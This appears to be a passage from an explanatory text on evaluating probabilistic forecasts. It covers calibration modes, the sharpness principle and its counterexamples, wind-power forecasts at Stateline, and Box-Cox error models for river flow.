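For the trips, the pooled variance of 28 is the square of the average standard deviation (21.8) plus the variance of s (6.2). The variance of s cannot be negative, so the pooled standard deviation is at least as large as the average one, and the two are equal only when the noise is constant. Here the pooled value is 13% larger. The rule depends on the normal shape. As shown earlier, the 50% intervals from pooled residuals were narrower than the true ones and still had the right overall coverage.

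The same identity limits what we can learn from summary statistics. Leutbecher and Haiden approximate the CRPS by inserting one overall spread and one overall error variance into their formula, separately for each location and lead time. The approximation works well for the upper-air weather variables they tested. It would fail for the trips, because the root mean squared spread and the root mean squared error are both 5.29 minutes for each forecaster, so the formula would give both forecasters the same CRPS of 2.99 minutes.

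A decomposition of the interval score shows where the loss arises. Allen and colleagues write the expected score as uncertainty minus discrimination plus miscalibration. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who issues the same interval for every case, based on the overall distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is the improvement available from the information in the forecasts, and miscalibration is what the forecaster loses by stating the wrong interval given that information. For the 90% intervals of the constant-noise forecast, the result is

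45.6 − 26.3 + 5.9 = 25.2.

The true forecast has the same uncertainty and discrimination but no miscalibration, so its score is 19.3. The constant-noise intervals still show which trips are long, so all of their loss relative to the true forecast comes from miscalibration. A forecaster could remove that loss by adjusting the margins, without learning more about the trips.

With real data, each case usually has its own interval, and analysts must estimate the correct one from neighbouring cases. Allen and colleagues do this with isotonic distributional regression, which assumes only that higher intervals go with higher outcomes, and they advise using at least 500 cases. In their simulation of 1,000 cases, an ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 88% of outcomes, and those of an "unfocused" forecaster, who mixes the right distribution with a shifted copy, covered 89%. By coverage, the ideal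 forecaster looked no better, but the unfocused one had more miscalibration in the decomposition and a worse interval score, at 4.56 against 4.23.

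## Wind speed and wind power: equal coverage, different sharpness

Gneiting and colleagues simulated four forecasters whose PIT histograms are all nearly flat, although only one forecasts the true distribution. In each of 10,000 cases, they drew a number μ from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then drew the outcome from N(μ, 1). In weather forecasting, μ would be an accurate description of the current state of the atmosphere.

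- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states N(μ, 1).
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of the outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but states an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted by 1, up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example that Hamill published in 2001, hands each case at random to one of three students. One student's mean is 0.5 too high, another's is 0.5 too low, and the third has the right mean but states a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

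| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |

Every coverage figure is within 1.3 percentage points of its target, so coverage does not distinguish the ideal forecaster from the others. The interval widths and both proper scores do differ between forecasters, and all three measures give the same ranking.

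The unfocused forecaster always states an equal mixture of two normal curves one unit apart, the true curve and a false copy. The false copy lies above the true curve half the time and below it the other half, so over many cases the outcomes come from the upper and lower curves equally often, as stated, and the histogram is flat. Grouping the cases by forecast level shows the error. When the mean of the stated mixture is 2, the false copy is usually the upper curve, and the outcomes average only 1.62.

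The coverage errors of Hamill's forecaster cancel in a similar way. The 90% intervals of the two biased students cover 86% of outcomes and those of the third student cover 97%, for an average of 89.4%. Here, sorting the forecasts by interval width is enough to reveal the difference in coverage, because only the third student states the wider intervals.

### Three modes of calibration

Gneiting and colleagues used these forecasters to distinguish three modes of calibration. All three are conditions on averages over cases, where F is the stated distribution in each case and G is the true one.

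- Probabilistic calibration: G(F⁻¹(p)) averages p for every probability p. Here F⁻¹(p) is the stated p-quantile, and the condition is equivalent to a uniform PIT.
- Marginal calibration: F(x) and G(x) have the same average for every value x. The forecasts, averaged together, must reproduce the long-run distribution of outcomes.
- Exceedance calibration: G⁻¹(F(x)) averages x for every threshold x. Take the stated probability of staying below x, and find the value that the outcome really stays below with that probability. These values must average x.

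| Forecaster | Probabilistic | Marginal | Exceedance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | yes | yes | no |
| Unfocused | yes | no | no |
| Hamill's | almost | no | no |
| Sign-biased, states N(−μ, 1) | no | yes | yes |
| Mean-biased, states N(μ + 1, 1) or N(μ − 1, 1) at random | no | no | yes |

The climatological forecaster fails exceedance calibration because its stated distribution is too wide in every case, so a threshold of 2 corresponds on average to a true value of 1.41. The unfocused forecaster fails marginal calibration because the average of its stated distributions has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. Hamill's forecaster misses probabilistic calibration by at most 0.0032 at any p, which is far too little to see in a histogram.

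The sign-biased forecaster predicts high values when low ones are coming, but still satisfies two of the three modes of calibration. The modes are logically independent, and Gneiting and colleagues give an example of every combination.

In practice, analysts can check only two of these types of calibration. To check marginal calibration, they plot the average predictive distribution function minus the observed one, and the difference should stay near zero. There is no obvious way to check exceedance calibration with data, because it requires the true distribution in each case.

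### Two-hour forecasts at Stateline

The same paper compares three methods of forecasting hourly average wind speed two hours ahead at Stateline, a wind energy centre on the Oregon-Washington border. The evaluation covers May to November 2003, with 5,136 forecasts per method.

The persistence method takes the latest observed speed as the forecast level and adds each of its 19 most recent errors to that level to form a distribution. The autoregressive method removes the daily cycle, predicts the remainder from its own recent values and gives a normal distribution. The regime-switching space-time method also uses measurements from two nearby weather towers, identifies the current atmospheric regime and fits a separate model for each regime.

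| Method | Coverage of 50% and 90% intervals | Average width of 50% and 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) | Mean absolute error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9%, 89.2% | 2.63, 7.51 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6%, 90.4% | 2.74, 6.55 | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2%, 88.4% | 2.20, 5.31 | 0.97 | 1.34 |

The autoregressive method has the best 90% coverage, but its 50% intervals cover 55.6% of outcomes and its PIT histogram has a hump. The constant-noise forecaster in the simulated example had the same combination, which suggests that here too the true spread varies more than the forecast spread.

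The order of the PIT values in time supports this reading. Forecasts two hours ahead overlap, so the PIT values of neighbouring hours may be correlated even if the forecasts are ideal, but values two or more hours apart should not be. Gneiting and colleagues checked the correlations of the PIT values and of their squared distances from ½, which are large when outcomes land in either tail. For the autoregressive method, the correlations were positive at lags of up to five hours. Outcomes in the tails therefore came in clusters, and a forecaster could have allowed for this by widening the intervals after the first one. A histogram cannot show this clustering because it discards the order of the cases.

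The persistence method has a different fault. Its histogram is flat, but its squared distances are negatively correlated at lags of 15 to 20 hours, a pattern that Gneiting and colleagues found hard to interpret. The method's window of 19 errors may be responsible. The 90% interval runs from the smallest of the 19 to the largest, so one extreme error can widen the intervals for most of a day, and outcomes then fall closer to the middle.

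Gneiting and colleagues use box plots, which they call a sharpness diagram, to show the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of each method's interval widths. Persistence intervals vary most in width, followed by the regime-switching and then the autoregressive ones. The averages in the table do not show this order. The narrow spread of the autoregressive widths is consistent with the clustered surprises, since that model's variance changes only as its 40-day training window moves forward. However, more variation in width does not by itself make a forecast better. The persistence method varies its intervals most and has the worst CRPS, probably because 19 errors are too few to estimate a spread reliably.

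The regime-switching intervals are slightly too narrow, with 88.4% coverage. If the errors are roughly normal, making the intervals 5% wider would bring coverage to 90%, and they would still be about 15% narrower than the autoregressive ones. The regime-switching method also had a lower CRPS than the autoregressive one in all seven months. If the two were equally good, the probability of this would be 1 in 128.

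Most of this advantage comes from better forecast levels. The regime-switching method's mean absolute error is 12% lower than the autoregressive method's, and its CRPS is 13% lower, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of a varying spread. An earlier result that Gneiting and colleagues cite is better evidence, because the autoregressive forecasts improved once the model allowed the variance to change.

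### Changing volatility and the forecast level

In the regime-switching model, the stated spread grows with recent volatility, measured by how much the wind speeds at the three sites have changed from hour to hour. This differs from level-dependent uncertainty. Suppose the forecast is 8 m/s on two afternoons, one after hours of steady wind and the other after a front has passed. A model whose variance depends only on the forecast level gives both afternoons the same interval, while a volatility model gives the second a wider one.

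Large forecast errors can cluster in time because uncertainty depends on the forecast level or because volatility changes for other reasons. Wind speed changes slowly, so even errors that grew only with the level would stay large for several hours during strong winds. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst can divide each residual by the standard deviation typical of its forecast level. If the squared results are still correlated over time beyond what overlapping forecasts would produce, volatility changes for reasons other than the level. The analyst can also compare coverage after steady and changeable hours among cases with similar forecast levels.

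Both effects can operate at once. Tankov and Tinsi (2021), in *Decision making with dynamic probabilistic forecasts*, show successive forecasts of a French wind plant's output at one fixed time. The interval doesn't always narrow as that time approaches, and its width may not follow the expected output closely. Their models therefore track the mean m and a measure of uncertainty V as separate quantities. For positive quantities such as wind speed, one model describes the revisions of the mean as

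dm / m = √V ρ dW,

where dW is a small random shock and ρ depends only on the time remaining. A typical revision is thus proportional to m and also to √V, so the uncertainty can double while the level stays the same.

A wind producer who faces penalties for delivering too little may need to buy power as a precaution when the forecast interval widens, even if expected output has not changed. In Tankov and Tinsi's simulations, a trader who used the full forecast distribution as it changed earned about 5% more than one who used only point forecasts.

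### From wind speed to power

For wind power, the level itself matters a great deal. A turbine produces nothing in very light wind. Its output then rises steeply with wind speed and levels off at full capacity. A simple S-shaped curve reproduces this pattern. With v for wind speed in m/s and p for output as a share of capacity, let

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − 8)/1.25)).

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p)/1.25, which is greatest at half capacity and close to zero at both ends. For small errors,

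error in power ≈ slope × error in wind speed.

The table applies the full curve to a wind speed interval of ±2.5 m/s, about the average width of the regime-switching method's 90% intervals at Stateline.

| Forecast wind speed | Output at that speed | Slope (percentage points per m/s) | 90% interval for output | Width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 4% | 3 | 1% to 23% | 23 |
| 6 m/s | 17% | 11 | 3% to 60% | 57 |
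| 8 m/s | 50% | 20 | 12% to 88% | 76 |
| 10 m/s | 83% | 11 | 40% to 97% | 57 |
| 12 m/s | 96% | 3 | 77% to 99% | 23 |

The same uncertainty about wind speed produces a power interval more than three times as wide at half capacity as near zero or full capacity. The intervals near these limits are also lopsided. At 4 m/s, output can fall by only 4 percentage points but could easily rise by 19.

This variance function rises and then falls as the forecast level increases. A Breusch-Pagan test on the forecast level alone can miss this pattern because it looks for a linear trend. If most forecasts are for low output, the analyst sees only the rise, and a model in which spread grows with the level would fit the data well but give intervals that are far too wide near full capacity.

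Real turbines depart from the simple curve in storms, when they shut down to avoid damage. A forecast of full output in a gale should therefore include some chance of no output. Output at a given wind speed also varies with factors such as air density, which adds uncertainty that the curve leaves out.

As long as the curve is fixed and rising, converting a wind speed forecast into a power forecast does not change its calibration. An outcome at the 90% point for speed is also at the 90% point for power, so every PIT value stays the same. The CRPS does change. Written as an integral over wind speeds, the CRPS for power is

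∫ (F(v) − 1{v ≥ y})² × slope(v) dv,

where F is the forecast distribution of wind speed and y the observed speed. This is a weighted CRPS of the kind described in the previous section, with the slope of the power curve as the weight. Mistakes about whether the wind will exceed 8 m/s count most, and mistakes about whether it will exceed 15 m/s count for almost nothing. The better of two wind speed forecasts can therefore be the worse one for power.

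### Bounded distributions and the logit scale

A normal distribution with constant variance ignores the limits on output. A margin of 38 percentage points is right for a forecast of half capacity, but at a forecast of 4% of capacity it would give an interval from −34% to 42%. The limits also restrict the spread. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so at a mean of 4% the standard deviation cannot exceed 20 percentage points.

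The beta distribution automatically stays within the limits. With mean m and concentration parameter ν, its variance is m(1 − m)/(1 + ν), which is again largest when the mean is half of capacity. Forecasters can also adapt the normal distribution by censoring it, which moves the probability beyond a limit onto the limit itself, or by truncating it, which discards that probability and scales up the rest.

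The choice of distribution should depend on how often observations fall exactly on the limits. At Stateline, the cut-off normal forecasts gave positive probability to a wind speed of exactly zero, but hourly averages below 1 m/s almost never happened. Gneiting and colleagues report that the marginal calibration plot showed this mismatch at low speeds and that truncated distributions brought small but consistent improvements. Turbines, however, often produce exactly zero power or exactly their full capacity. A truncated normal or a beta distribution gives both events zero probability, so a power forecast that uses either one needs to add separate probabilities for them.

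Another solution is to transform the output to a scale without limits. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), equals (v − 8)/1.25 for the curve above. A constant spread in wind speed therefore becomes a constant spread in the logit, so a constant-noise model is correct on that scale. In the table, every interval is the central logit ± 2, converted back to output. A more general version applies the logit to a power of p, which allows for curves steeper on one side than the other.

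The logit transformation has two drawbacks. First, the logit of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite, and the analyst's arbitrary choice of a replacement value can affect the fitted spread. Replacing zero output with 1% of capacity gives a logit of −4.6, while 0.1% gives −6.9. Second, the median converts back correctly but the mean does not. At 4 m/s the median output is 3.9% of capacity but the mean is about 6.8%, because the distribution has a long upper tail. A grid operator who adds up the medians of many wind farms in light wind would therefore underestimate their expected total.

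### A calibrated forecaster sharper than the ideal one

The Stateline comparison follows the rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that following this rule is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast, and called this the sharpness principle. They deliberately stated it loosely because it was unclear how strong the calibration had to be. A weaker version holds only that a sufficiently calibrated forecast is at least as spread out as the ideal one.

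Their counterexample shows that probabilistic calibration is not enough. In a numerical version, gusty and calm hours are equally common, and wind speed errors are normal with a standard deviation of 4 m/s in gusty hours and 1 m/s in calm hours. For gusty hours, a forecaster states an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviations of 4 and 2 m/s. For calm hours, the forecaster states the same mixture at half the width, with standard deviations of 2 and 1 m/s.

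| | Gusty hours | Calm hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of this forecaster's 90% intervals | 81% | 99% | 90% |
| Width of 90% intervals: this forecaster, ideal (m/s) | 10.5, 13.2 | 5.2, 3.3 | 7.8, 8.2 |
| Variance: this forecaster, ideal | 10, 16 | 2.5, 1 | 6.25, 8.5 |
| CRPS: this forecaster, ideal (m/s) | 2.30, 2.26 | 0.59, 0.56 | 1.44, 1.41 |
| 90% interval score: this forecaster, ideal (m/s) | 17.6, 16.5 | 5.3, 4.1 | 11.5, 10.3 |

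The PIT is exactly uniform over all hours, yet the forecaster is sharper than the ideal one by both average width and average variance. As with the width-minimising formula in the first section, it is sharper because it understates the spread where it is large and overstates it where it is small. The ideal forecaster still ranks first on both proper scores.

Gneiting and colleagues could prove the weaker version only for constant forecasts. If a forecaster states the same distribution F every time and is probabilistically calibrated, then the variance of F is at least the average variance of the true distributions. The reason is that F must be the average of the true distributions, and therefore

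variance of F = average true variance + variance of the true means.

For the climatological forecaster in the simulation, this gives 2 = 1 + 1. The two sides of the theorem are equal when all the true means are the same, even if the true variances differ. In the gusty and calm hours, a constant forecast would have a variance of 8.5, the same as the ideal forecaster's average, even though it doesn't distinguish gusty hours from calm ones, so average variance is a poor measure of sharpness when the spread changes rather than the mean.

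Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, claimed to extend the theorem to all probabilistically calibrated forecasts, but the counterexample above contradicts this claim. The proof assumes that a given PIT value is equally likely to come from any period. That would be true if the forecasts were calibrated in each period separately, but calibration on average does not guarantee it. In the counterexample, PIT values near 0 or 1 come mostly from gusty hours.

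*Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (Machete, 2012) recounts a counterexample that Pal published in 2010. The forecaster states an exponential distribution in each of two periods. The outcome is the larger of two draws from the stated distribution in the first period and the smaller of two in the second. Over both periods, the low and high PIT values balance exactly. If the stated mean is 4 in the first period and 1 in the second, the average stated variance is 8.5 and the average true variance is about 10.1.

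The principle also fails under the other two modes, exceedance and marginal calibration. In an example from Machete, the outcome is always drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, but the forecaster alternates between a uniform distribution on the lower half and one on the upper half. These forecasts are exceedance calibrated. They are also marginally calibrated, because together they cover the range evenly. Yet each forecast has only a quarter of the true variance, and half of all outcomes fall where the forecast gave them zero probability.

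Machete then argued, incorrectly, that any forecaster with both probabilistic and marginal calibration over a finite set of periods must be either ideal or constant. A forecaster can pair up the periods and, in both periods of each pair, forecast the average of the two true distributions. Both conditions then hold within every pair and so overall, yet the forecasts are neither ideal nor constant. Measured by variance, this forecaster is no sharper than the ideal one, so the example leaves open whether the two modes of calibration together would support the weaker principle.

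Machete also objected to variance as a measure of sharpness and preferred entropy, which is low when a distribution concentrates its probability on a small set of values, even if those values are far apart. One calibrated forecaster in the paper has a slightly higher average variance than the ideal forecaster but a lower entropy. Which forecaster is sharper may therefore depend on the measure.

### Why auto-calibration makes the principle true

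Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, proved the sharpness principle for auto-calibrated forecasts. Let S be a proper score for which lower values are better, and let S(F, F) be the expected score if the forecast distribution F were true.

1. If forecasts are auto-calibrated, the outcomes that follow each F have the distribution F. The average score therefore equals the average of S(F, F).
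2. S(F, F) depends only on the forecast and is small when F is concentrated, so it measures sharpness. For the CRPS it is half the average distance between two draws from F, and for the log score it is the entropy.
3. Among auto-calibrated forecasts, ranking by sharpness is then the same as ranking by score. The ideal forecast has the best expected score, so it is also the sharpest.

The forecaster in the gusty and calm hours fails at the first step because the stated distributions imply an average CRPS of 1.30 m/s, but the actual average is 1.44 m/s.

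The proof also determines which measure of sharpness to use, because each score comes with its own. *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner* (Tsyplakov, 2015) later added that a forecaster with more information can issue a sharper ideal forecast. The towers near Stateline provide such information in practice.

Tsyplakov was replying to James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis, who had criticised the principle and proposed a different standard for time series. Their standard, complete calibration, requires PIT values to be independent of one another as well as uniform. Tsyplakov points out that this guarantees an ideal forecast only when the forecast is based solely on the series' past values. Even then, the usual tests can fail. In one artificial series, each value depends on the previous one through a transformation so complicated that standard PIT tests detect no dependence,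 and N(0, 1) looks like a perfect forecast. A forecaster who knew the transformation could state a far narrower distribution, which would have a better average score.

As Tsyplakov concedes, the principle remains hard to apply because perfect auto-calibration may be impossible. The principle does not rank forecasts that fall short of perfect auto-calibration.

### Resolution instead of sharpness

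Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, replaces sharpness with resolution, which measures how much information the forecasts contain about the outcomes. For any proper score,

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

This decomposition has the same form as the one for interval scores in the previous section, with resolution in place of discrimination. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) had already related a similar decomposition to the sharpness principle, but for outcomes with a limited number of categories. Pohle's version covers point forecasts, intervals and full distributions.

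Pohle illustrates it with forecasters much like those at the start of this section. The outcome is again N(μ, 1), with μ drawn from N(0, 1), and the score is the squared error of the forecast mean, so uncertainty is 2. One new forecaster observes μ with added error (variance 0.5 in the table) and reports the observation as if it were exact.

| Forecaster | Forecast mean | Resolution | Miscalibration | Mean squared error |
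|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Informed | μ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sign-reversed | −μ | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Noisily informed | μ + error | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| Noisily informed, after recalibration | ⅔(μ + error) | 0.67 | 0 | 1.33 |

The sign-reversed forecaster has as much resolution as the informed one. A user who noticed the pattern could flip the sign of every forecast and do as well as the informed forecaster. A user could not detect this value from sharpness, because both forecasters state the same variance.

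The noisily informed forecaster shows why a principle limited to calibrated forecasts can mislead. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated and the noisily informed one is not, so requiring calibration would rule out the noisy forecasts in favour of the constant one. But the noisy forecasts have a lower squared error whenever the variance of the observation error is below 1. Under the log score, they do better only when that variance is below 0.69, because the score also penalises the forecaster for stating a variance of 1 when the noise has made the true errors larger. Pohle argues that forecasters often face this choice in practice, for example when adding variables to a model brings in information but also estimation error.

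Resolution is much harder to measure than sharpness, which requires only the forecasts. Measuring resolution also requires estimating how outcomes are distributed after each forecast. This is feasible when the forecast is a single number or an interval, but full distributions can vary in too many ways for most datasets to support the estimate. Pohle therefore still sees a practical role for sharpness in evaluating full distributions.

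## River flow: transforming the data so that errors have constant spread

The logit scale removes wind power's lower and upper limits. River flow has only a lower limit, zero, and its forecast errors keep growing as the flow rises. Hydrologists therefore often model the errors on a logarithmic or similar scale, where a constant spread is a reasonable assumption, and convert the results back into flows.

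### Why errors grow with the flow

A typical hydrological model estimates river flow from rainfall by tracking how water fills and drains a few imaginary stores in the catchment, the area of land that feeds the river. If the rain gauges miss a fifth of the rain and the modelled flow is therefore a fifth too low, the error is 0.2 cubic metres per second (m³/s) when the river carries 1 m³/s, and 20 m³/s when it carries 100 m³/s. Putting a flood peak an hour late also causes large errors while the river is rising, but the same delay causes little error in dry weather, when the flow hardly changes in an hour.

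*A likelihood framework for deterministic hydrological models* (Ammann, Fenicia and Reichert, 2018) adds three more sources of error: simplifications in the model, uncertain parameters, and inaccurate flow records. Many gauging stations measure the water level and convert it to a flow with a rating curve, which is hard to check during floods. The combined errors are usually skewed to the right because flow cannot fall below zero. They also have fatter tails than a normal distribution and persist from one time step to the next.

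### Two error models

Weighted least squares keeps the errors normal but lets their standard deviation rise with the predicted flow q̂, for instance as

standard deviation = a q̂ + b.

Weighted least squares gets its name from the fitting step, in which the analyst divides each squared residual by its variance so that a few floods do not dominate. Its symmetric normal curve is a weakness here because it gives some probability to negative flows. That probability is 11% if the standard deviation is 80% of the prediction.

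The alternative is to apply a function z to both the observed flow Q and the prediction, and to assume constant noise on the new scale:

z(Q) = z(q̂) + η, where η is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Hydrologists commonly use the transformation that George Box and David Cox published in 1964:

z(q) = ((q + A)^λ − 1) / λ if λ is not zero, and z(q) = ln(q + A) if λ = 0.

With λ = 1, the transformation only shifts the flows by a constant. With λ = 0.5 it is essentially a square root, and with λ = 0 it is a logarithm. The small offset A keeps the logarithm defined when the flow is zero.

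Each λ implies a variance function. For small errors, the error on the transformed scale is the error in flow times the slope of z, and the slope of z is (q + A)^(λ − 1). Dividing by the slope gives

error in flow ≈ η (q̂ + A)^(1 − λ).

The standard deviation of the flow errors is therefore roughly σ q̂^(1 − λ) when A is small. It is proportional to the predicted flow for λ = 0, to its 0.8 power for λ = 0.2 and to its square root for λ = 0.5, and it is constant for λ = 1. The table uses values of σ that give all four versions a standard deviation of 3 m³/s at a predicted flow of 10 m³/s.

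| λ | Standard deviation at 1, 10 and 100 m³/s | 90% interval at 1 m³/s | 90% interval at 10 m³/s | 90% interval at 100 m³/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log) | 0.30, 3, 30 | 0.61 to 1.6 | 6.1 to 16.4 | 61 to 164 |
| 0.2 | 0.48, 3, 19 | 0.43 to 2.1 | 5.9 to 16.0 | 73 to 135 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0.95, 3, 9.5 | 0.05 to 3.2 | 5.7 to 15.5 | 85 to 116 |
| 1 (none) | 3, 3, 3 | −3.9 to 5.9 | 5.1 to 14.9 | 95 to 105 |

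The choice of λ makes little difference at 10 m³/s. At 100 m³/s, the interval from the log transform is ten times as wide as the one from the untransformed data, and at 1 m³/s it is about a tenth as wide.

### From simulated errors to skewed intervals

The intervals in the table come from converting the endpoints back exactly. For λ = 0.5 and a prediction of 100 m³/s, the square root is 10 and the 90% margin on the square-root scale is 0.78, so the endpoints are 9.22 and 10.78, which square to 85 and 116 m³/s. The interval extends further above the prediction than below it because the inverse function gets steeper as flow rises. As with the logit, the median converts back exactly but the mean does not. Under the log transformation, the mean is 5% above the median if σ is 0.3, and 65% above if σ is 1.

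For a whole series of flows, forecasters usually simulate. An autoregressive model makes each transformed error depend on the errors before it:

η(t) = φ₁ η(t − 1) + … + φₚ η(t − p) + y(t),

where y(t) is a new random shock, called the innovation, and p is the order of the model. The forecaster draws the shocks, builds up the errors, adds them to the transformed predictions and applies the inverse of z. Repeating this many times gives a set of possible flow series, and the middle 90% of the values at each time step form the 90% interval.

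In *Recent learnings towards achieving high quality probabilistic predictions in practical applications*, Kavetski, McInerney and colleagues (2021) attribute the advantage of the log transformation over weighted least squares to this skewness and to the fatter tails. Both methods can make the spread proportional to the flow, but weighted least squares keeps the error distribution symmetric. Ammann and colleagues see a drawback in the transformation because a forecaster cannot change λ without altering the spread, skewness and tails together. They prefer to specify the distribution directly in units of flow, with separate parameters for each feature, partly because hydrologists find flows easier to discuss than Box-Cox parameters.

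The hydrological model should also be fitted on the transformed scale. Hunter, Thyer and colleagues (2021), in *High-quality probabilistic predictions for existing hydrological models with common objective functions*, fitted a model to untransformed flows at Yackandandah Creek in Australia and then added an error model with λ = 0.2. The intervals were far too wide because the average residual on the transformed scale changed with the predicted flow, and the error model included this bias in its estimate of the noise. Making the average error a linear function of the transformed prediction largely solved the problem without refitting the hydrological model.

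### Reliability, precision and volumetric bias

Hydrologists often judge such forecasts with three measures, for which lower values are better.

- Reliability is their word for calibration. The analyst sorts the PIT values and plots them against the values expected from a uniform distribution. The measure is twice the average distance between this curve and the diagonal, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if every observation lies beyond the same end of its predictive distribution.
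- Precision is their word for sharpness. It is the average standard deviation of the predictive distributions divided by the average observed flow.
- Volumetric bias is the difference between the total predicted and total observed volume of water, as a share of the observed volume.

As a benchmark, the reliability measure is 0.20 for normal forecasts that have the right mean but a standard deviation that is always twice the true one, or always half of it. If the standard deviation is off by a factor of 1.28 instead, the measure is 0.08.

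Kavetski and colleagues note that the CRPS combines all three attributes, but they find separate measures more informative. Separate measures show what is wrong with a forecast, but they don't give an overall ranking when one scheme is more reliable and another more precise.

### Eight schemes and no winner

*Improving probabilistic prediction of daily streamflow by identifying Pareto optimal approaches* (McInerney, Thyer and colleagues, 2017) compared eight error schemes on 23 catchments in Australia and the United States. Seventeen of the rivers flow all year (perennial) and six sometimes run dry (ephemeral). The schemes included ordinary and weighted least squares, Box-Cox transformations with fixed and with fitted λ, and the more elaborate log-sinh transformation.

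No scheme was best on all three measures. Three were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other scheme was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. These were the Box-Cox transformations with λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 and, for perennial rivers only, the log transformation. They performed much better than the rest. Across the ephemeral catchments, their median precision was 40% of observed flow, compared with 105% for an average scheme among the others, and their median bias was 4%, compared with 25%.

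The trade-off arises partly because reliability and bias weight the flows differently. Reliability gives every day the same weight, and most days have low flows. Bias depends on the total volume of water, much of which can come from a few floods. A small λ suits the many low-flow days, but it also gives the forecast a long upper tail. This raises the predicted mean, which can add to the bias if the tail is too long.

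McInerney and colleagues found that fitting λ to the data often made forecasts worse. In perennial catchments, the fitted value tended to suit the low flows and gave what they call "abysmal precision in high flows". The many low-flow days can push λ below zero, which makes the upper tail extremely long. With λ = −0.2 and the same spread at 10 m³/s as in the table, the 90% interval at 100 m³/s runs from 48 to 234 m³/s, and one outcome in a thousand exceeds 570 m³/s. Under the log transformation, one outcome in a thousand exceeds about 250 m³/s.

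### Rivers that run dry

The log transformation does badly on ephemeral rivers because their flow is sometimes zero. Suppose the model predicts the river's average flow on a day when the bed is dry, and the offset A is 1% of the average flow. The log residual is −4.6, compared with about ±0.3 for an ordinary error of 30%. The normal curve is symmetric on the log scale, so the error model treats a flow of about 100 times the average as equally likely. With λ = 0.2, the equally likely high flow is only about 11 times the average.

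A better treatment is to censor the distribution at zero, both when fitting the error model and when forecasting, so that the probability below zero becomes the chance of a dry day. Kavetski, McInerney and colleagues (2021) tested this on 74 Australian catchments in *Probabilistic streamflow prediction and uncertainty estimation in ephemeral catchments*. In the 29 catchments that were dry on 5 to 50% of days, censoring during fitting improved the log scheme's median precision from 4.3 to 0.6 and its median reliability from 0.1 to 0.05. The gains were smaller with λ = 0.2, because the zeros had affected that scheme less.

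Neither transformation worked in the 11 catchments that were dry on more than half of all days. The predictive median equals the hydrological model's prediction, which is never negative, so the forecast probability of a dry day can never exceed 50%. In one catchment, which was dry on 61% of days, 63% of observed flows above 0.25 mm a day (flow divided by catchment area) exceeded the upper 95% limit during the period plotted, even with censoring. Rivers that are dry this often need a model with a separate probability of zero flow.

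For perennial rivers, λ = 0.2 and the log transformation are both good choices. For rivers that are dry for up to half the time, λ = 0.2 is safer, preferably with censoring. For users who care mainly about high flows or total volumes, λ = 0.5 can be better, though the forecasts will be somewhat less reliable.

### Hourly flow in seven catchments

Flash floods can rise and fall within hours, so daily averages may hide their peaks. Prieto, Kavetski and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Simple Box-Cox probabilistic models for hourly streamflow predictions*, tested the four values of λ in the table above on hourly flows in seven catchments in Spain, Switzerland and the United States. They split each record into two periods and predicted each period with models fitted to the other.

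The next table gives results for a third-order autoregressive error model, averaged over the seven catchments. The daily and monthly figures come from adding up simulated hourly flows.

| Transformation | Reliability: hourly, daily, monthly | Precision: hourly, daily, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.078, 0.083, 0.216 | 0.372, 0.346, 0.169 |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.103, 0.100, 0.211 | 0.387, 0.355, 0.157 |
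| λ = 0.5 | 0.163, 0.146, 0.233 | 0.507, 0.449, 0.166 |
| None | 0.276, 0.262, 0.387 | 1.079, 0.848, 0.433 |

At the hourly scale, the log transformation was significantly more reliable than the other three. Leaving the flows untransformed was worst for both reliability and precision. Prieto and colleagues report averages over the three time scales, where lower is better: 0.126 for reliability and 0.359 for precision with the log transformation, against 0.308 and 0.787 with none. The 0.359 seems to be a mistake, since the three log values for precision average 0.296. Correcting it would widen the gap.

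Without a transformation, forecasts can be imprecise overall and still have intervals that are too narrow in floods. If the flow is 1 m³/s in 90% of hours, 10 in 9% and 100 in 1%, the standard deviations in the table of intervals give a precision of 0.30 for the log transformation, 0.32 for λ = 0.2, 0.44 for λ = 0.5 and 1.07 for no transformation. This is close to the pattern in the seven catchments. The constant spread of 3 m³/s is narrow for a flood, but it is three times the flow in the 90% of hours when the river carries only 1 m³/s.

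### Why low flows dominate the reliability check

On the Oria river at Lasarte in Spain, the reliability plot for untransformed flows suggested that the intervals were too wide, but charts of the flow showed that they were too narrow during floods. Prieto and colleagues explain that most hours have low flows, so those hours determine the shape of the plot.

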